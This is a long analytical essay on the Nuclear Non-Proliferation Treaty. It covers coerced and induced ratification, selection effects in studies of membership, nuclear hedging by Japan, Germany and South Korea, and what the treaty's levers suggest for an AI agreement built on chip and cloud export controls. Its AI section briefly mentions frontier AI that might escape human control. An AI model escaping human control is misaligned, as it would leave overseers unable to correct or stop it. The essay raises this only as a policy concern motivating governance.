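Scholars also disagree about individual cases, and any coding of threats would reflect those disagreements. Sukin thinks American threats to withdraw military support probably helped to bring South Korea into the treaty. O'Mahoney lists nine works that credit American coercion, including those by Verdier and by Way and Sasikumar, but argues that Canada was responsible because it threatened to withhold reactors. By the definition used here, Canada's condition was an inducement. South Korea's ratification could therefore be coded as American coercion, Canadian coercion or a Canadian reward.

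### Threats that leave no record

A private threat that works quickly may never become public, so public sources can understate how often threats succeed. Suppose a patron quietly threatens 30 clients. Twenty ratify at once, and nobody outside hears of the threats. The patron then threatens the other 10 in public, and three of them ratify. A researcher using public sources would find that threats worked in three cases out of 10, when they had worked in 23 out of 30.

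Governments also have reasons to hide the effect of pressure. Cuba refused to join for more than thirty years, then joined in late 2002. Earlier that year an American official, John Bolton, had accused it of having a biological weapons programme, while Washington was making similar accusations against Iraq. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, writes that Bolton's threat apparently coerced Cuba into joining. Tom Sauer, another reviewer in the roundtable, objects that there is no clear evidence of this. Gibbons answers that a Cuban document admitting it is unlikely to turn up, since states rarely confess to yielding to an old enemy. She is right about the documents, but without them her explanation depends mostly on the timing.

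Miller partly avoided the problem in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*. To test whether sanctions deter, he compared states that depended on the United States with states that did not, before and after the threat of sanctions became believable. He included states whether or not Washington had punished them.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The same method could work for ratification, because American and Canadian policy changed at a known date. For every country and year, researchers would need to know how many American troops were stationed there, what share of its nuclear fuel and equipment came from the United States and Canada, and what those two governments said in private about the treaty. The explanations would then predict different patterns of ratification.

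| Evidence | Reassurance | Fear of losing protection | Fear of losing nuclear supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in troop numbers | States ratify while troops stay or increase | States ratify after hints of withdrawal | No clear pattern |
| The change of policy in 1974 | Protected states join no faster than before | Protected states join faster | Customers join faster, with or without a guarantee |

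Neutral customers would be especially useful. Switzerland, for example, had no guarantee but bought American reactors, and it ratified in 1977.

In Verdier's results, three variables (rivalry, population and Rio Pact membership) failed a test of whether their effects stayed constant over time, but guarantees did not. If guarantees had worked mainly as a means of American pressure, their effect should have grown after 1974. The test detected no such change, which is slight evidence against the view that allies ratified out of fear of losing protection. However, early Soviet pressure could have hidden a later increase on the American side, so researchers would have to estimate the two superpowers' guarantees separately.

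The private messages would take the most work to collect, though the State Department's cables from 1973 to 1979 are public and searchable. Coders could record each time an embassy raised the treaty, what it offered or threatened, and how the host government responded. They would have to include countries that nobody pressed and countries that refused, and it would help if they did not know when each country ratified. Even then, the cables would be better evidence of what Washington said and reported than of what its clients believed.

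## Whether membership restrains states or only sorts them

Suppose that 100 states decide whether to join a treaty against nuclear weapons, and that the treaty has no effect on what any of them does. Eighty have no interest in the bomb, and all of them join. The other 20 are interested, and five of them join while 15 stay out. Forty per cent of the interested states then pursue weapons, at the same rate among members and non-members. As a result, two of the 85 members (2.4 per cent) and six of the 15 non-members (40 per cent) have a weapons programme.

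Non-members would be 17 times as likely as members to seek a bomb because of a selection effect, meaning that the states that join already intended to behave as the treaty requires. Someone comparing the two groups might wrongly conclude that the treaty works very well. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, the political scientist Richard Betts sees the real treaty in this way, as an effect of non-proliferation and not a cause of it.

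### How much a treaty asks

In the early 1990s several scholars noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises even though violators are rarely punished. They concluded that most violations were administrative failures and that treaties needed better management more than enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this conclusion overlooked how governments choose their treaties.

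They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. She finds equally few in both districts and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise avoid treaties they expect to break, so a good compliance record may only show that the treaties are easy to keep.

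Downs and colleagues measure difficulty by a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need heavier punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

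The NPT's depth depends on what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from either the situation when states signed or the trend before that. Hardly any of the treaty's non-nuclear members had a bomb in 1968, so by the first standard it required almost nothing of them. By the second it may have required a great deal, since President Kennedy feared in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them now.

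Kennedy's fear is a poor baseline because many of the countries he worried about never wanted a bomb. Of the eight countries on the Defense Department's 1963 list, five never built one, and two of those five, Canada and Sweden, had largely turned away from the idea before the treaty was finished. The treaty substantially constrained the other three, Italy, Japan and West Germany, but it required little change from most of the states that ratified quickly.

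### Screening and constraining at the IMF

Scholars have debated selection most closely over a monetary treaty rather than an arms treaty. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997.

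Countries changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and from then on they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The IMF usually waits until a country has removed most of its restrictions before urging it to accept Article VIII, so signing partly certified what a government had already done.

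Researchers cannot directly measure some of the reasons for this behaviour, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. Von Stein therefore estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict together, and let unmeasured causes affect both. She concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain states.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that means to comply is more likely to sign, but once it has signed, its reputation would suffer if it later cheated. They added that a government may remove its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused the change. Von Stein had already answered this point by noting that restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, which is hard to explain if governments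 were worried about their reputations.

Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's numbers. Her estimate of the treaty's effect was about 13 points, compared with Simmons's 27. When they ran her model without its correction for selection, the estimate rose only to about 16. Most of the gap therefore came from other modeling choices, mainly how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

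They then paired new signatories with non-signatories that had imposed restrictions just as often over the previous four years and were similar in income, openness and other respects. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, though the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points. This method cannot rule out unmeasured differences between the two groups. In a later review, Simmons still called the available methods "highly imperfect".

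Early compliance is just as hard to interpret for the NPT. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it acceded. If it did so in order to join, the treaty deserves some of the credit, but a comparison of members with non-members would miss that effect because South Africa was not yet a member. If it disarmed for other reasons and then joined, accession only formalized a decision it had already made.

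### Matching members with similar outsiders

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu applied matching to the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data from 1970 to 2000. Because researchers cannot observe how much a government wants the bomb, Fuhrmann and Lupu inferred how willing each state was to join the NPT from its record of joining other treaties. They then compared members with non-members that looked similar on this measure and others.

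Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports estimates that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing them in a given year, and a member a 1.14 per cent chance.

How much this proves depends on how well the record of other treaties measures interest in the bomb. In the opening example, a perfect measure would show that the treaty has no effect, because two of the five interested members and six of the 15 interested non-members pursue weapons, or 40 per cent of each group. But if the measure wrongly counted 20 of the 80 uninterested states as interested, the comparison would be between 25 members with two programmes (8 per cent) and 15 non-members with six (40 per cent). The useless treaty would then appear to cut the risk to a fifth.

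Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to overturn their result, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. Being wrong about a quarter of the uninterested states would be a large error, but not an absurd one. A government's treaty record mostly shows how readily it makes commitments in general, and it can sign many other treaties and still want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding is much better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but it probably overstates the treaty's effect.

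Fuhrmann and Lupu also tabulated 13 statistical studies of the NPT and proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This is surprising, because selection should make the treaty look more effective than it is. The small number of weapons programmes probably explains some of the mixed and null results. If membership halved the risk among the five interested members in the example, it would prevent one programme, reducing the members' total from two in 85 to one in 85. A difference that small could appear or disappear depending on whether researchers counted one country's laboratory work as a weapons programme.

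CSIS also raises a problem that more data would not solve. Some members never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one, joined reluctantly, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions put it out of reach. Still others have leaders who want a bomb but inherited the treaty from a government that did not. All of them have reason to look as if they never wanted one, so researchers cannot tell them apart. Economists call such a question "fundamentally unidentified" because the choice to join is too closely tied to the other factors that affect the outcome.

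Cases of inherited membership may be the most useful for studying restraint, because the current leaders did not choose to join. Iran's Islamic government inherited the shah's 1970 ratification. It stayed in the treaty and later built enrichment plants in secret. It then had to deal with inspectors, whose reports from 2003 described much of the programme. Membership did not stop the work, but it gave inspectors the right to ask questions and other governments a legal basis for sanctions.

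CSIS makes a similar case for the treaty as a whole. Safeguards make secret work easier to expose, and fear of exposure deters some governments from starting, although nobody can count programmes that never began. CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea may be an exception, because it might have had a bomb by 1994. Iraq came close, and its case led the IAEA to start checking whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct.

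### How the treaty could work with little punishment

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the NPT nor the IAEA is designed or empowered to enforce the rules. By the logic of Downs and colleagues, a treaty that requires so much of some members should therefore have failed. Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) explains why it did not.

He again answers with the assurance problem, citing the treaty's track record as evidence. A government willing to give up the bomb as long as others do needs reassurance more than the threat of punishment.

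The state in the earlier example, which fears being left without a bomb, should abstain if it thinks its neighbour is at least 75 per cent likely to abstain. If it knows nothing particular about its neighbour and judges by the treaty's record of two cheats among 85 members, it would put that chance at about 98 per cent. It would keep abstaining until the number of cheats passed 21. A regime can therefore survive a few unpunished violations, but a long run of them could make many members reconsider at about the same time.

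Kaplow found that the record influences later compliance, using data on weapons programmes between 1968 and 2010. He expects the record to matter most to states whose security depends heavily on whether others comply.

The finding is suggestive, but violations that come close together may have a common cause. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so their programmes might have overlapped even if none of the three governments had cared about the treaty's record. In a 2024 article, Kaplow also found that the causes of proliferation have changed over the decades, so estimates based on the years 1970 to 2000, or even 1970 to 2010, may not apply to governments today.

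Kaplow also argues that sorting is useful in itself. In the opening example, an intelligence agency that watched only the 15 non-members would find six of the eight programmes. Real governments have more to go on than membership, because the NPT is one of many agreements on nuclear weapons and materials, and a state's choices about them show how much scrutiny it will accept. Inspection arrangements alone come in seven combinations, from no agreement to comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol. Members have taken almost ten years on average to bring a safeguards agreement into force, although the treaty allows eighteen months, and in 1995 only 55 per cent had a comprehensive agreement.

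Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* finds that, among states that pursued nuclear weapons, those whose memberships suggested stronger support for non-proliferation were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear plants. Kaplow thinks other governments expect such states to respond to diplomacy, or to be less dangerous if they do get a bomb.

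This would help a regime with little enforcement capacity focus it on the hardest cases. It also gives a government that plans to cheat a reason to join more agreements as cover. Kaplow's argument therefore depends on each agreement placing some burden on the states that join, such as wider access for inspectors.

The treaty's rules can also make some acts more revealing. The NPT lets a state remove nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines, which looks like an easy way to get bomb material. Kaplow argues that a state using this loophole today would in effect be admitting to a weapons programme.

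### Reluctant members

If most members already had no interest in nuclear weapons when they joined, the inducements in the grand bargain produced little restraint. The 80 uninterested states in the example would have abstained without them. Reactors or promises of disarmament might still have persuaded these states to accept inspectors, and on Kaplow's account their good behaviour reassures others. But the treaty can directly reduce the number of weapons programmes only by changing what interested states do, and pressure from a patron is one way to bring more of those states in.

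Suppose patrons push ten of the 15 outsiders into the treaty, and that membership now halves the chance that an interested state pursues weapons.

| | Members with programmes | Non-members with programmes | All programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 interested states join, treaty has no effect | 2 of 85 | 6 of 15 | 8 |
| 5 interested states join, treaty halves the risk | 1 of 85 | 6 of 15 | 7 |
| 15 interested states join, treaty halves the risk | 3 of 95 | 2 of 5 | 5 |

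The treaty in the bottom row prevents three programmes, but 3.2 per cent of its members cheat, compared with 2.4 per cent under the treaty that does nothing. A few violations by reluctant members can therefore be a sign that a treaty has reached the states it most needs to restrain, while an absence of violations may only mean that those states never joined.

South Korea and Taiwan both had weapons programmes when they ratified, so they are good cases for studying the treaty's effect, though neither is among the few clear cases of coerced ratification.

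Weapons work continued in both countries after ratification, and American demands did more than the treaty to curb it. The treaty supplied a legal standard and, in Taiwan, inspectors who found suspicious features at the reactor.

This is also a problem for Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate. A state that depended on the United States when it joined the treaty usually remained dependent afterward. Unless researchers measure that dependence and the private threats that came with it, they will credit the treaty with some restraint that the United States caused.

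A better test would be a reluctant member that was still bound by the treaty after its patron had lost its leverage. Taiwan comes closest. It returned to plutonium work in the 1980s, after its alliance with the United States had ended, which suggests that the treaty did little to restrain it without American pressure. Ukraine has stayed in the treaty although Russia broke its promises to it, which suggests that the treaty does restrain states. However, Ukraine also depends on Western arms, so its restraint may owe as much to its suppliers as to the treaty.

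## Weapons capability that remains after joining

Taiwan could resume plutonium work in the 1980s because it had kept a reactor, used fuel and trained chemists after joining the treaty. The treaty lets members keep all of these and, under inspection, enrich uranium to any level, reprocess used fuel and store any amount of separated plutonium. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) describe such latent capability as technology that the non-proliferation regime permits, which is one reason they expect it to spread.

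Inspectors can report missing material, but they cannot lengthen the time a government needs to build a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide into the metal parts of a weapon in one to three weeks, much less than the three months' notice required to leave the treaty.

The right to keep these plants makes it easier for a reluctant state to join. Suppose a government sees a one-in-five chance of a future danger that only a bomb could meet, and that facing it without one would do the country 50 units of harm. If joining means giving up everything needed to make a bomb, the expected harm is 10 units. If the government can keep its plants and would have a three-in-four chance of finishing a bomb in time, the expected harm is 2.5 units. A patron could then get the state to join with a quarter of the reward or threat. Japanese officials reasoned in a similar way in 1975,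 when they pointed to the exit clause.

### Hedging and the problem of proof

The political scientist Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), defined nuclear hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a workable option to get nuclear weapons fairly quickly. The country must be able to do this with its own technical capacity, in anywhere from several weeks to a few years. Levite placed hedging between pursuing a bomb and abandoning the effort. He thought it helped explain why the dozens of nuclear powers that people feared in the 1960s never appeared, since some governments had stopped partway.

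A centrifuge plant alone does not make a state a hedger under this definition, because hedging is a strategy and the plant may exist only to make reactor fuel. In a later Wilson Center book chapter, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment, Levite warned researchers to consider other explanations for nuclear activity and to look for good primary evidence.

There is evidence that Japan was hedging, but its reprocessing also has other explanations. A Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969 said that Japan should keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons, whether or not it joined the treaty. This closely matches Levite's description of hedging, though it was one ministry's paper and not a cabinet decision. Japan also has little uranium of its own, and its planners hoped that breeder reactors would free it from imports. Its power companies now have a further reason to support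 reprocessing, because they are running out of room for used fuel. By December 2025 the cooling pools at 17 plants were nearly 80 per cent full, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, a wire story published by AM 920 The Answer. A government with these problems might keep reprocessing even if it had no interest in a bomb.

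### What three American allies kept

| | Enrichment | Reprocessing | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Plant at Gronau, run by a joint company with Britain and the Netherlands | Pilot plant closed in 1990, large plant cancelled in 1989 | 0.0 tonnes (end of 2024) |
| Japan | Plant at Rokkasho | Large plant at Rokkasho, planned for completion in fiscal 2026 | 44.4 tonnes (end of 2025) |
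| South Korea | None | None | None |

**West Germany** had the strongest early position. American intelligence estimated in 1966 that it could have a device ready to test in about a year if it ignored safeguards. *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (Kühn, 2024) quotes Franz Josef Strauss, the former defence minister, privately telling a physicist that he was not so stupid as to think Germany could afford its own bomb, but that he wanted the capability as a bargaining chip. In return for signing the treaty, Brandt wanted a free hand in peaceful nuclear technology. The enrichment company, Urenco, dates from the year after he signed, and a reprocessing plant opened at Karlsruhe in 1971.

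Germany later gave up most of this without any demand from other countries. Protests stopped a very large reprocessing plant at Gorleben. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, more than 70 per cent of West Germans opposed nuclear energy, and the Social Democrats turned against it. The country abandoned a second reprocessing project and a breeder reactor after spending 9 billion dollars on them. In 2005 the last plutonium in its store at Hanau went to France.

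Kühn asks at each stage whether Germany's option to build nuclear weapons was necessary for security, credible to outsiders and acceptable at home. By the 1990s the answer to all three was no. When Chancellor Angela Merkel sped up the closure of the country's reactors in 2011, security was "certainly not on the agenda at all", according to Wolfgang Ischinger, a former chairman of the Munich Security Conference.

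**Japan**, by contrast, was the only non-nuclear-weapon state pursuing commercial reprocessing in 2017, according to The Japan Times (2017). It has 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which 9.9 are in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). The plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,200 weapons at 8 kilograms each. Japan promised in 2018 to reduce the total, but it used none in 2025. The amount in Japan rose by 1.3 tonnes that year because France shipped back plutonium as reactor fuel.

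The IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful use. Japan publishes more detail than international guidelines require, including the 3.2 kilograms of plutonium that its reprocessing plants could not account for in 2025. Small gaps can arise when instruments are imprecise or powder sticks to equipment. They will matter more once the Rokkasho reprocessing plant starts operating. The Nation Thailand's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* describes it as due for completion in fiscal 2026. If the plant separated its planned 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure that to within 1 per cent, they could not be sure about 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

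**South Korea** got neither kind of plant, but its scientists kept experimenting. In August 2004, a few months after it accepted wider inspections under the Additional Protocol, the government told the IAEA that researchers at a state institute had enriched 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. It also admitted that scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982, but said it had not authorised the work in either case. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. The amounts were far too small for a weapon, and nobody has shown that officials were trying to keep open the option of building one.

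The simplest explanation for the difference between Japan and South Korea is how far each had got with reprocessing when Washington objected. Japan had already built its plant at Tokai, while South Korea had only a contract to buy one. In a 1988 agreement, Washington gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel. Ellen Kim (2026) of the Korea Economic Institute notes that South Korea asked for the same consent and did not get it.

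### Latent capability as a bargaining tool

Strauss's bargaining chip is the subject of Tristan Volpe's work. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state gets the most out of the threat to build a bomb when it has neither too little nor too much latent capability. The threat persuades Washington to pay only if two things are believable, namely that the state could build the bomb and that it will refrain if Washington agrees to its terms. Each technical step makes the threat more convincing and the promise less so. These invented figures show how the best position can be in the middle:

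| What the state has | Washington believes the threat | Washington believes the promise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactors only | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| A first enrichment or reprocessing plant | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Large plants and a stockpile | 95% | 30% | 29% |

Volpe argues that a state's bargaining leverage peaks when it can first produce bomb material. After that, its promises become harder to believe because large programmes are hard to reverse. He accepts that governments rarely build expensive plants just to bargain with them, but says they often use the plants that way once they have them. He returned to the subject in a book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023).

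His theory fits West Germany's bargaining in the 1960s slightly better than Japan's bargaining over Okinawa, when Japan had scientists and plans but little nuclear material. It would also explain why Japan gets no obvious diplomatic benefit from its 44 tonnes of plutonium today, though a simpler reason is that Japan does not threaten anyone with it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, disagrees with the theory about states with the most advanced capability. It argues that an enrichment or reprocessing plant helps a state in nearly every situation, because a state that is only a few months from a weapon leaves its target little time to interfere.

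### Benefits and costs

States can use latent capability to bargain with a patron. Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) examines whether it can also deter enemies. Its theory chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways this could work. A state can threaten to build a bomb if a rival misbehaves. It can threaten to build and use one during a war. Or it can leave enemies unsure whether it already has one, as Iraq did with some American commanders in 1991.

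Two of Fuhrmann's examples came from countries that had ratified the treaty in 1970. In 1974 the shah of Iran said that his country might need nuclear weapons if others got them. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, said that whether Yugoslavia had to make a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". So neither country regarded membership as ruling out nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann's data cover 1939 to 2012. According to Lodgaard's review, 13 countries got as far as making bomb material in laboratory quantities, ten more could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten built weapons. *Influence Without Arms*, NSI's account of a talk Fuhrmann gave in 2025, reports that he found states with restrained programmes tend to benefit, for instance because their adversaries adopt friendlier policies. States that seem to be seeking weapons face hostility and sometimes attacks on their plants.

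In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark are more pessimistic. They compared states with and without enrichment or reprocessing plants across a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". States with such plants were no less likely to be the target of a military dispute, and were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

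Part of the disagreement comes from putting countries such as Japan and Iran in one group, since an average over both describes neither well. Fuhrmann's division into restrained and ambitious programmes is an improvement, but it brings back Levite's problem. Outsiders often judge a programme's purpose by how well they get on with the government, so Japan would look less restrained if it were an enemy of the United States.

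States in danger are also more likely to build the plants, which would make latency look less protective than it is. Even so, Iran's experience supports Mehta and Whitlark, who predicted that its latent capability would harm its economy and security more than help them. Iran has since suffered renewed sanctions and American and Israeli attacks.

### Whether coercion leaves more hedging

A state that joined under threat seems likely to hedge more than one that joined for a reward. The argument is that a coerced government still wants the bomb and will keep as much of its ability to build one as it can.

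The holdings of the three allies do not fit this. The United States pressed Japan least over joining, yet Japan has the most material. South Korea, which it pressed hardest, has no plants, and neither does Taiwan, which faced even more intrusive demands. American coercion of South Korea and Taiwan targeted the plants, so it removed the means of hedging, whether or not it changed the motive. The pressure on West Germany to join the treaty did not target its plants.

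Whether a member state enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel depends more on its wealth and industry than on how it was persuaded to join. The Netherlands joined without any known threat and shares Urenco's technology. Brazil joined in 1998, after reconciling with Argentina, and enriches uranium. Rich states tend to have the capability, but hardly anyone suspects the Dutch of keeping it as a weapons option, and there is evidence of such a deliberate strategy for only a few rich states, including Japan and West Germany.

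The argument may hold better for the desire for nuclear weapons than for the plants that could help make them. Polls in recent years have found that over 70 per cent of South Koreans favour having their own nuclear weapons, a much higher share than in Japan. But South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour that regularly threatens it, which is enough to explain the result. Three or four countries are too few to separate the effect of old American threats from that of present North Korean ones.

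### South Korea's talks with Washington

In 2025 the United States offered South Korea some of what it had once denied the country. After a summit that October, President Donald Trump backed nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea and said the United States would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The same package included 350 billion dollars of South Korean investment in the United States.

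Park's *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula defense* (2026) reports that formal negotiations began only on 2 June 2026. By July the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were going much more slowly than expected, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim. Later that month Washington signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that might allow enrichment there after a two-year study, although Trump said the next day that the kingdom would first have to normalise relations with Israel. The Korea Times' *[ED] US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complained that Washington was treating an old ally worse than Saudi Arabia. Trump and President Lee Jae Myung discussed submarines and fuel rights for about half an hour at the United Nations in September, according to Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (2026).

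On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine programme in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s. The country still has no fuel for the submarines. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk 2026) reports that Seoul wants a separate military agreement, like the one that lets the United States and Britain help Australia, to avoid revising its civilian nuclear agreement with Washington. The two governments had held one meeting of vice ministers on this. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that month, have traditionally been cautious about nuclear transfers. On 18 November the South Korean newspaper *Financial News* described the fuel talks as stalled and said that politicians from both main parties planned to lobby the Democrats.

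Volpe's theory suggests that Seoul's position is awkward because South Korea can make only a weak threat without a plant, and public talk of a bomb makes its promises less believable. Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned that such talk could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Supporters of a change would rather rely on trust. Maru Kim (2026), in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington’s Nuclear Rules*, accepts that the old limits responded to a real danger but argues that the country has changed since.

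Either project would bring South Korea closer to a bomb than it has been since 1975. An enrichment plant would do so more directly, while submarine fuel would be outside ordinary inspections for long periods.

### German and Japanese doubts about American protection

Germans are again discussing whether to get nuclear weapons, mostly because they doubt Trump's commitment to Europe. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he had begun talks with French President Emmanuel Macron about European nuclear deterrence within NATO. Payne reports that some politicians in the far-right party Alternative for Germany want German nuclear weapons, and that a serving brigadier general, Frank Pieper, has called for tactical ones. One survey found Germans evenly split on the question, while others found most opposed.

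Payne doubts that Germany will leave the treaty under present conditions. He notes that Germans worry about American intentions and hardly at all about the number of American weapons, so a friendlier president could do much to reassure them. Germany would also have to start a weapons program almost from nothing. It has no reprocessing plant or working power reactors, and it shares control of its enrichment technology with the British and Dutch governments. French protection would be quicker than building its own weapons, and West Germany took care in 1969 to keep a European arrangement possible.

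Japan has debated allowing American nuclear weapons into the country more than building its own. In November 2025 Japanese media reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was considering a review of the third of Sato's principles, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. Dropping the ban would let American ships carry nuclear weapons into Japanese ports and tie Japan more closely to the United States. The following month an official in her office told reporters that Japan should have its own bomb, and the government quickly repeated its support for the principles.

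## Which of these levers an AI agreement could use

Researchers who want a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from the NPT. They worry mostly about frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, which could help people build weapons or attack computer networks and might one day escape human control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified rules on frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to training more capable systems until researchers know how to make them safe.

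The nuclear record is more relevant to Belfield's idea than to the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. The NPT let the superpowers keep and enlarge their arsenals, so its history is mostly about how strong states got weaker ones to give something up. In the proposed halt, the two strongest states would give up the most, and the NPT's nearest equivalent to that is the weak disarmament promise in Article VI.

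### Access to chips and cloud computing

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to reactor fuel. Developers train a system on thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and then need more chips to operate it. A government or company can buy the chips or rent time on them from a cloud company.

Few firms control the supply. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and in nine of those countries the centres offer no GPUs.

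Reactors and fuel drew states into the NPT once states could no longer easily buy them without joining. Chips look like a stronger lever than reactors were because they seem harder to get elsewhere. Belfield adds the condition that AI progress must continue to require ever more computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken his proposal.

The United States already restricts chip exports, mainly to hold back China. The Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in 2022, and in January 2025 it issued a tiered licensing system that applied worldwide. That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. In December 2025 Trump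 announced that Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A much stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting abroad the chips they cannot freely import. These were the terms in early December:

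| Buyer | American terms |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms using H200-class chips in China | Case-by-case licences, shipments of each product limited to half of its American sales, checks on remote users |
| Chinese firms renting large amounts of computing abroad | Licence required, with a deadline of 17 February 2027 for data centres that already serve them |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required, except for American-headquartered companies whose suppliers report the sales |
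| Other countries on Washington's lists of security concerns | Licence required |
| Most remaining countries | No licence, unless the chips will serve Chinese firms |

The Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules, sets out the limits on H200-class shipments. The November rule treats firms from other countries under an American arms embargo the same way as Chinese firms. It applies when a data centre supplies them with more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an earlier model widely used for training.

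China has also limited the trade. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but would have to justify each request (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Analysts thought Beijing wanted temporary relief for its AI companies but still aimed for self-sufficiency (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received their first chips, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, and Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China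 Despite US Approval*, 2026).

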